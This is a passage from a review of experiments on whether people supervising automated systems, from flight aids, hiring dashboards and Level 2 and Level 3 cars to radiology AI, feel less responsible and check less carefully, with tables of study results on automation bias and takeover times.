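*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined what people do when they can hand a morally awkward task to a machine. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to give a machine explicit rules, 50 percent when they chose examples to train it, and 15 percent when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit.

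Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. This resembles blame dilution, but the main comparisons do not include a rating of how responsible people felt. The researchers found no evidence that people writing instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents to. The vagueness of the instruction may therefore matter more than whether a machine or a person receives it.

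Tontrup and Sprigman measured perceived responsibility in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Their participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35 percent did, and they gave away less money than those who didn't. Participants who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to use the AI, the difference in giving may reflect existing differences between the two groups as well as any effect of the AI.

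### Why the answers differ

The main experiments made different comparisons and asked about different things.

| Study | Comparison | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | One option or several | Responsibility for a crash | Lower with one option |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI partner or human partner | Share of responsibility for a mistake | Higher with an AI |
| Le and colleagues | Virtual partner or none | Control over the outcome | Lower with a partner |
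| Douer and Meyer | Accurate or less accurate system | Own contribution to decisions | Lower with the accurate system |

A person can feel more responsible when working with an AI than with a colleague, and still feel less responsible than when working alone. In the lending experiments, participants who imagined working alongside an AI rated their own responsibility between 48 and 59 out of 100. Someone who approved the loans alone would presumably have given a much higher rating, with no partner to share the responsibility. If so, working with an AI reduces the responsibility a person feels by perhaps half, and working with a human reduces it slightly more.

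In the cost-benefit account, a fall of that size leads a supervisor to skip a check only if the check was barely worthwhile before. This is a rough guide, since a slider score for an imagined mistake does not measure how someone weighs a real loss.

The drone and lending results are also consistent if people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. In the lending study, the AI seemed constrained and the human free. In the drone experiment, the AI limited the human's options, and people with only one option felt less responsible. If so, the lending result may not hold for agents that plan their own work and make many decisions without asking. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI has broad authority or when procedures restrict the human.

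The form of the question also matters, because a slider that divides responsibility between two parties forces one share down when the other goes up. It therefore cannot show whether both the supervisor and the AI's developer come to seem less responsible, a possibility that should worry anyone who relies on human oversight. Faas and colleagues used separate scales, so a participant could hold everyone fully responsible or nobody responsible.

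### What ratings leave out about checking

None of these experiments tested whether people who feel less responsible also miss more errors. A sound alerted the drone supervisors to every emergency. The lending participants had no applications to read. The quality inspectors had to judge every item and learned immediately whether they were right, and 40 percent of the items were defective. A supervisor of a reliable agent, by contrast, has to keep looking for rare errors without an alarm, often without finding out what she missed.

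In the first circle game experiment, people acted in 68 percent of trials with Bobby and 82 percent of trials alone. Bobby sometimes stopped the circle first, which left people with fewer chances to act, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean they made less effort.

The drone experiment weakly suggests that feelings and performance are linked. Among people with a choice, each additional point of perceived autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points more accuracy, according to the earlier paper by Faas and colleagues. People may have performed better because they felt autonomous, or felt autonomous because they had just saved a drone. Those who found the work more meaningful took slightly longer to decide but were no more accurate.

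Another problem is that the drone and lending participants rated responsibility after they knew that something had gone wrong, whereas supervisors have to check an agent's work before they know. A developer may feel terrible about a deleted folder even though she felt hardly any responsibility when she approved the command. Her rating after the loss would be weak evidence of how carefully she had read the command.

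Ratings can also stay the same while performance changes, as they did in the circuit-board experiment. A questionnaire alone would not have shown that people missed defects.

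## Experiments that change responsibility and measure checking

To test whether responsibility affects checking, researchers have to make some people more answerable than others and record what they do, and few have tried this. In a flight simulation published in 2000, students who had to answer for their accuracy showed less automation bias. In a hiring task published in 2023, students who learned that the decision was legally theirs did not check significantly more than others. Newer experiments mostly vary pay instead of accountability, with mixed results.

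### A simulated flight with an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a computer task that imitates part of an airline pilot's work. Students used a joystick to follow a moving circle, and they also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a point on a map. Some students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the map and gauges were always right.

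In one experiment, 80 students, some with an aid and some without, each dealt with 100 events over eight short flights. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of those six. The aid also gave six false instructions, which students could have caught by glancing at the map or gauges, but they followed 3.92 of them on average. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

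Students who made more of these errors agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility", with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for false instructions. They also agreed more strongly that the aid had improved their accuracy, with nearly the same correlations, 0.44 and 0.59. These results are consistent with blame dilution, but the students answered the questions at the end. They may have checked less because they trusted the aid, and only later described this as handing over responsibility.

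Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, ran an experiment that made students accountable for different aspects of a simulated flight task. Accountability for overall performance or decision accuracy reduced automation bias. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, summarise the result as students verifying the automated aid's recommendations more and making better decisions. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not help.

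This is probably because people put their effort where they expect questions. A student who expects to explain her joystick work will watch the moving circle, which won't show her that the aid has missed a gauge. If she has to defend her speed, she has a reason to follow the aid without checking anything else. If she has to defend her accuracy, she needs to compare the aid with the gauges and the map. The same is true if she has to defend her overall performance, because that includes accuracy.

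*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) reports a compatible result from 52 students who had to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat. Their automated aid was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

Telling people to check seems to do less. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. One group were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and a second that they must. A third group were also told about the errors people tend to make with such aids and how to avoid them. Of six false instructions, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 on average, respectively, and only the third group did significantly better than the others. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction nor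 adding a second crew member made a difference. None of these measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no alert.

### Pilots who felt accountable

The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance.

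Mosier and colleagues also report that pilots who themselves felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had already described the same pattern in parallel studies of students and commercial pilots.

Blame dilution would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that feeling accountable made the pilots check, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The failed manipulation is also hard to interpret, because pilots answer to an airline and a licensing authority throughout their careers, and a short experiment may not add much to that accountability.

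### Telling people that the decision is theirs

An employer can easily tell supervisors that they are responsible for a decision. Kupfer and colleagues tested such a notice with ninety-three people, most of them psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them all. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

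Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all the relevant information before deciding. Another group read about Article 22 of the GDPR. They were told that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the selection, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards, though nobody actually questioned them.

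| Average for each group | Basic description | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The warning led people to open significantly more detail pages for the first job and spend significantly longer on the transcripts for the second. The notice of responsibility made no significant difference to any measure of checking. Neither text led to significantly better choices, although people who read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group did. The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, since every group chose more than four suitable applicants out of five.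 People who opened more detail pages chose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second.

With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the notice. The notice added an estimated two detail pages, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from four fewer to eight more, which includes the seven pages that the warning added. A rough calculation from the published averages also suggests that the difference between the warning and the notice could be due to chance. The results therefore don't establish that warning people works better than telling them they are responsible.

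It is also unclear whether the notice made anyone feel more responsible. Participants rated how far they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible for the decision "due to the GDPR". People who had read the notice averaged 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 in the basic group. But the other groups had not read about the GDPR, so the notice might have raised ratings without making people feel more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that everyone in a laboratory expects the experimenter to judge them, which may have made the other groups feel responsible too.

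### Answering for the outcome or for the process

Kupfer and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak effect, based on what people expect to have to justify. Under outcome accountability, people have to justify how a decision turned out, while under process accountability they have to justify how they reached it. For example, a recruiter might have to explain why the person she hired was a poor choice (outcome), or which documents she read before she rejected someone (process). Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for the process, but not when they were responsible for the outcome.

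The distinction matters especially when errors are rare. If one command in 200 is harmful, a developer who answers only for outcomes can approve the other 199 unread and never be questioned about them. If she may have to explain any approval, she has a reason to read every command. Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, nevertheless treats it as an open question which kind of accountability leads to more accurate judgements.

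The hiring experiment cannot settle whether this explanation is right, because its notice combined accountability for outcome and process. Participants were told that they were responsible for the selection, which is an outcome, and that they would be asked about their reasoning, which is part of the process. The flight experiments fit the explanation poorly, because accountability for accuracy helped, and accuracy is closer to an outcome than to a process.

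### Missing defects while feeling responsible

Cymek and colleagues measured both checking and felt responsibility in their circuit-board experiment, but they did not try to change how responsible people felt. The robot missed five defects, and students who worked after it caught about one fewer of these than students who worked alone. The images were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students examined and for how long.

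Students in both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each board, which took them about 19 seconds at first and 11 by the end. Afterwards, they agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search, had done a very good job and had felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students who worked after the robot kept up the routine of moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this to a study in which pilots looked at their plane's flight mode display but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

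If supervisors' catch rates can fall while they feel just as responsible, blame dilution cannot fully explain poor checking. Reminding these supervisors of their responsibility would probably not help much, because they already feel responsible and believe they are trying hard. Time spent and pages opened, which Kupfer and colleagues used to measure checking, could also fail to show a decline in attention.

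The experiment supports this only tentatively. The students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so the groups may have differed before they saw any boards. The statement they rated, "I felt responsible for the task", is also vague. A student could agree because she felt responsible for searching every board, but still think any defect the robot missed was the robot's mistake.

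Working with the robot also increased the total number of defects found. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and missed five. If students left its marks in place, each student and the robot together found about 94, while a student working alone found about 77. An employer would be right to use the robot but would still have a problem if the defects it missed were the dangerous ones.

### Pay, feedback and confident advice

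Recent experiments with AI have mostly tried to motivate people with money. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants corrected labels that a system had suggested. Performance-based pay did not improve their accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the study as a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Participants with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. A bonus for accuracy did not raise their overall accuracy either, although it seemed to help with harder items.

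A bonus combined with feedback had a much larger effect. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave faulty advice. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether their answer was right. They rejected 42 percent of the faulty advice, while the others rejected 20 percent. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, their separate effects are unknown. The feedback may well have mattered more, since bonuses did little in the other two experiments. Someone who follows the assistant and then learns that the answer was wrong has reason to think it errs more often than she had assumed, even if she feels no more responsible.

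That would fit the cost-benefit account, and so does a result in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). In its online fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. How likely the AI seemed to be right changed from one claim to the next, but the participants' responsibility presumably did not. Warnings may work in a similar way, by making errors seem more likely. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments in a medical setting that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

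A bonus gives people a reason to be accurate but does not require them to justify their decisions to anyone. The failure of a bonus is therefore weak evidence against holding supervisors accountable by making them explain their decisions.

### From students to people at work

Students have little to lose if a simulated plane misses a waypoint or an invented applicant is turned down. People may check more carefully when the work is their own. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The difference may come from having a reason to check, as the survey suggests, but experts also know more and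 can spot an error with less effort.

Professionals still accept some of a machine's errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. The participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, and they were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. The AI label could have made them feel less responsible for correcting the grade, or it could equally have made them think the grade was more likely to be right.

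In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people from small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria described verifying AI output before it went to outsiders who might question it. One sales and marketing lead looked for references to defend the output even when it seemed "quite correct". These are self-reports, and the researchers did not plant errors to see how many participants caught.

Holding students accountable for accuracy probably makes them check more during a short task. The evidence that it works by making them feel more responsible is much weaker, because people may also check more to avoid embarrassment. The direct test with professional pilots found no significant effect. These experiments also don't show how long any effect would last. A student who expects questions at the end of a session is in a different position from a developer who approves commands every day and has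 never had to explain an approval.

In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a trial registered by researchers at IIMB, a business school in India, participants forecast demand for a product with or without an AI tool. The researchers vary how accountable participants are for the AI's errors and, separately, how much they trust it. The trial began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027.

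## Takeover experiments in Level 2 and Level 3 driving

Drivers act as supervisors when their cars steer and brake automatically. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control.

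The two levels are worth comparing because their technology can be almost the same. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, a review of 36 simulator studies, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) observe that a Level 2 and a Level 3 system can differ only in who assumes responsibility.

According to the blame dilution hypothesis, drivers should watch the road less at Level 2 than when they drive themselves, and less still at Level 3. But the rules allow a Level 3 driver to read a book, so reading one is weak evidence of how responsible she feels. Drivers who do less or more than the rules require provide better evidence, such as those who look away at Level 2 or keep watching at Level 3.

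### The rules for Level 3, and the cars

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) explain that the regulation restricts these systems to certain roads, such as motorways that physically separate opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Since a 2022 amendment, a system may drive at up to 130 km/h if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop.

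If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins that stop. It may begin sooner if a serious fault occurs. In ten seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

The two German carmakers that pioneered Level 3 in Europe have largely retreated from it. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, although it is still developing the technology. Mercedes-Benz has also given up Level 3 for now, according to *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* in the German trade magazine Autohaus. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that the company's new motorway system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h,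 but they must always be ready to take over. The system reaches Germany at the end of 2026 and the United States during 2027.

Liability is part of the reason carmakers are retreating from Level 3. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), points out that a Level 3 car takes over part of the driver's responsibility, which leaves its maker with higher testing costs and more legal risk. It also says that Stellantis, another large carmaker, shelved its Level 3 system before it went on sale. Who pays after a Level 3 crash still depends on national law and the facts of the case. At Level 2, carmakers can automate more and more of the driving while the driver still has the duty to watch.

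### From the alarm to the steering wheel

When a chime sounds in a Level 3 car, a driver who is reading on her phone has to notice it, look up, work out what is wrong, and decide whether to brake or steer. Then she has to put the phone down, move her hands and feet to the controls, and act. Some of these steps overlap. Researchers often time several of them separately, measuring, for example, how soon a driver looks at the road and how soon her hands reach the wheel.

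Takeover time is the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers often define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. If there is no request, they measure from the moment the hazard appears. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) subtract takeover time from the time available and call the remainder the takeover buffer. If a driver has seven seconds and takes three, her buffer is four seconds. A negative buffer means she acts too late.

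A driver who has taken the wheel may still not know what is going on around her. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover request before they watched the road ahead as much as they do in manual driving. By that measure, the UN regulation's ten seconds may be enough for most drivers to take control but not to regain their normal attention.

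### What makes a takeover slower or faster

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the most comprehensive analysis of takeover time. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry.

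Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives the best evidence about causes. The table shows the average differences Zhang and colleagues found. Differences marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
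| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds shorter |
| Request given, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

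A later meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, found longer takeover times at Level 3 after activities that occupied the driver's hands, blocked the view of the road or required a different kind of thinking from driving. Watching a film on a fixed screen may therefore delay a driver less than typing a message on a phone.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two levels and found that takeovers took an average of 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 at Level 3. Much of this gap could be due to the design of the experiments, because Level 3 studies more often gave drivers a side task and more time. A statistical model that adjusted for several of these differences still estimated 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 at Level 3 for an urgent takeover with an audible request and a visual side task. At 130 km/h, a car covers about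 19 metres in that extra half second.

This result fits the idea that drivers respond more slowly when watching the road is not their job, but it is weak evidence for blame dilution. Only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2, and the model had three broad categories for urgency. Drivers at Level 3 may also have known less about the traffic around them when the request came, regardless of how responsible they felt.

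Nearly all of these times come from simulators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond more slowly there than on a road because they perceive little risk. Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, and practice shortens takeover time. Some averages also exclude drivers who never responded, although these drivers matter most for safety.

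Results from real cars can be quite different. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who expected the system to fail now and then, so ordinary owners may not respond as quickly.

### Able to respond, or motivated to

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to respond quickly from her motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time may check her mirrors and adjust her seating position before she takes the wheel. Motivation may also explain why older drivers were not consistently slower, even though reactions generally slow with age. Older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

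How responsible a driver feels could affect her motivation, but takeover time is a poor way to detect this effect. One driver might take four seconds because she thinks the car should handle the problem, and another because she is checking for a motorcycle beside her. A very fast response can even be a bad sign, since some studies found that drivers given little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

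Most takeover studies don't measure how responsible drivers feel. Zhang and colleagues coded 18 features of each experiment, including the driver's age, the type of alarm and the side task, but none concerned how responsible the driver felt. The 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed all measured takeover time, but only eight reported how often drivers crashed.

Many experiments also don't let drivers choose whether to do a side task, which would be the most revealing choice. Soares and colleagues found that most studies with a side task made it compulsory, and some encouraged drivers to treat it as their main job, for instance by exchanging as many emails as possible. Only five studies let drivers decide whether to do the task in at least some of their experiments. If an experimenter tells a driver to play a game, we can't infer anything about her sense of responsibility from the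 fact that she looks away from the road.

Like the sound in the drone experiment, a takeover request alerts the driver to a problem he would otherwise have to notice himself. A developer who gets a permission prompt still has to find the error herself, so she is more like a Level 2 driver whose car fails without warning.

### Looking away at Level 2

At Level 2, drivers are still responsible for watching the road ahead, but they are more likely to look away from it and do other things, such as using a phone, than when driving manually. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) found this by combining 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving. Of these studies, 19 were on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

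Mental workload (how much of a driver's mental capacity the task takes up) did not differ significantly between Level 2 and manual driving. This weakens the argument that drivers look away because supervising is so easy that their minds wander. But the average may hide real differences, since some studies found a lower workload at Level 2 and others a higher one. Researchers also measured workload in many ways, from questionnaires to heart rate, and these measures often give conflicting results.

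Drivers might look away because they feel less responsible, or because they think glancing at a phone is less dangerous while the car is steering. The meta-analysis cannot separate these reasons because it covers workload, glances and side tasks but not how responsible drivers felt.

Supervising can also delay a driver's response to a hazard. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to brake or steer significantly later at Level 2 than in manual driving, and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted before the hazard became urgent.

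### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Even drivers watching the road can fail to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car on a Swedish test track. For half an hour, the car followed another almost perfectly at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved, revealing either a dummy car or a filled garbage bag in the lane. For 30 of the drivers, the test car braked by itself. The other 76 got no warning and had about three seconds to brake or steer. Twenty-one of them, or 28 percent, hit the obstacle while looking at it.

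To keep these 76 drivers attentive, the experimenters sent them a message to watch the road whenever they looked away too long or too often, and required 30 of them to keep their hands on the wheel. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used video of the same drivers to time their responses. Those who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no earlier than the others and crashed at a similar rate. Some drivers hit the obstacle without ever putting their hands on the wheel.

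The drivers' expectations seem to have mattered more than where they were looking. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95 percent of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77 percent said they had not realised they needed to do anything, or had realised too late. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car. But drivers rated their trust after the event, and a driver who has just hit a dummy car has a motive to say he trusted the automation.

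Attention was also relevant. Earlier in the drive, 70 percent of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little, a pattern the researchers associated with a higher risk of crashing. A driver confident that the car will cope may look away more during the drive and also wait too long when an obstacle appears. If so, a reminder to watch the road corrects the looking away but not the delay.

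In the cost-benefit account, these drivers misjudged p, the chance that the car would fail. Half an hour of almost perfect driving had given them good reason to think it was small. They also resemble the students in the seizure experiment who may have assumed that someone else had already gone for help. A person can assume this and still feel responsible for the outcome, so the trust ratings do not show whether these drivers felt less responsible. The crashes are therefore better evidence of mistaken expectations than of blame dilution.

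Telling drivers about their responsibility did not prevent the crashes. Sixteen of the 76 drivers had read detailed instructions that stressed their duty to supervise and intervene. The other 60 had received classroom training about a week earlier on the car's limitations, with examples of situations where they would have to act, including objects in the lane. After half an hour of smooth driving, some of them still expected the car to avoid an object in the lane.

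Victor and colleagues varied how much they told drivers about the drivers' role, but the experiment is a poor test of whether such information helps. Even the drivers with the briefest instructions knew that they had to supervise at all times. Only these drivers had a car that braked by itself, so their crash rate can't be compared with that of the others. A better experiment would give every driver the same car and training, and tell only half of them that they would have to answer for a collision.

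### Experts who kept watching at Level 3

Bazilinskyy and colleagues observed the opposite departure from the rules. They studied eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch driver testing organisation, whose work includes training new examiners. Each assessor sat in the back of a modified Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead. A professional driver behind a partition drove the car through real traffic jams, imitating a Level 3 system. The assessors knew they did not have to watch the road or keep their hands on the wheel while the system was active. They only had to be ready to take over by pressing two buttons.

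Most of the time, the participants kept supervising anyway. They checked their mirrors, looked for reasons behind the takeover requests and sometimes took over before a request, often because the car was holding up other traffic. One participant said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work." There were a few exceptions, such as an assessor who briefly checked his phone.

These assessors kept watching after they lost the formal duty to do so, which suggests that losing the duty is not enough by itself to make people stop. One of them put his alertness down to his profession, and another admitted that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often. Professional habit or pride may have kept the assessors feeling responsible for the driving. The researchers did not measure felt responsibility, however, so the assessors may have kept watching purely out of habit.

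The experiment gave the eight participants other reasons to stay alert. They had to think aloud, and an experimenter beside them sometimes asked where they were looking. They received 88 takeover requests in total, about one every seven minutes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that when interruptions are this frequent, constant watching may take less effort than repeatedly switching attention on and off. Watching would seem much less worthwhile if the system rarely required a takeover.

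Drivers may also be unsure whose duty it is to watch. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which people using a car with several levels of automation became confused about which level was active. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may look away without thinking she is doing anything wrong. She would need a clearer display rather than a stronger sense of responsibility.

Short drives don't show how drivers change as they get used to a system. The assessors spent an average of 73 minutes in the main part of the experiment, and the Volvo employees supervised for only half an hour before the obstacle appeared. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which people new to Level 2 used it extensively. Over time, these drivers reported doing more side activities and feeling less uncomfortable about not monitoring the car closely. They may have come to feel less responsible,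 or they may have learned that they rarely need to intervene.

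## Radiology: experiments with wrong AI advice and screening trials

A radiologist who reads scans with AI support is a supervisor in the loop, because nobody acts on a finding until she signs the report. Radiology studies can measure how often a supervisor is right, since a biopsy or a panel of experts can establish what an image showed, whereas takeover experiments mostly measure how fast a driver responds. In experiments, radiologists often follow wrong AI advice, but large screening programmes find more cancers when radiologists use AI.

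### Where the AI comes in

Hospitals use AI at several points in reading an image. It can give a second opinion while the radiologist reads, such as a marked region or a suggested diagnosis. It can also do triage, scoring each image beforehand to determine how many people read it, or how soon. Or it can serve as a safety net, which shows nothing until the radiologist has judged an image normal and then raises an alert if the AI rates it as highly suspicious.

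The consequences of an AI mistake depend on the AI's role. A wrong second opinion can influence a radiologist before she has looked for herself, and a wrong triage score may send a cancer to one reader instead of two. When the AI serves as a safety net and misses a cancer, the radiologist is no worse off than without it, unless she has become less careful because she expects an alert.

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. They can discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting, and they recall the woman for further tests if they still suspect cancer.

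### Mammograms with deliberately wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

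| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists at every level also misjudged about a fifth of the images for which the suggestion was right, so they were not simply copying the suggestions. These averages imply that the inexperienced group rated about 62 percent of the 40 images correctly and the very experienced group about 71 percent, compared with 70 percent for anyone who copied every suggestion.

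*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice. Dratsch and colleagues made up the suggestions, used the first ten to build trust, and then made 30 percent of the rest wrong. A hospital would probably notice if its system were wrong that often. The figures also compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

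*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI missed a cancer on 14 of them and raised a false alarm on 14. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 39 percent, compared with 71 percent without AI. They also looked at these cases less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, people missed more defects when they worked after the robot, but they did not search less. Blame dilution could make a radiologist look less, but so could ordinary trust in a system that is usually right.

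False alarms can mislead radiologists too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans for bulges in the arteries, and the AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. The study had only three readers at each experience level, so it is weak evidence that experience protects readers completely, especially since experience gave only partial protection in the mammogram experiment.

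An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers secretly altered 30 percent of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. Heatmaps highlighting the regions behind the AI's answer made the errors more persuasive to the six participating radiologists. In an earlier experiment described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), physicians who saw this kind of explanation were right 92.8 percent of the time when the AI was right and 23.6 percent when it was wrong.

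Dratsch suggested that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions (Medical Xpress, 2023). His experiment did not test this, because it varied the advice and not the radiologists' accountability.

### Radiologists who give good advice too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite tendency in a larger experiment with real AI predictions. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave the probability of each abnormality. It was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, measured against a standard set by five specialists.

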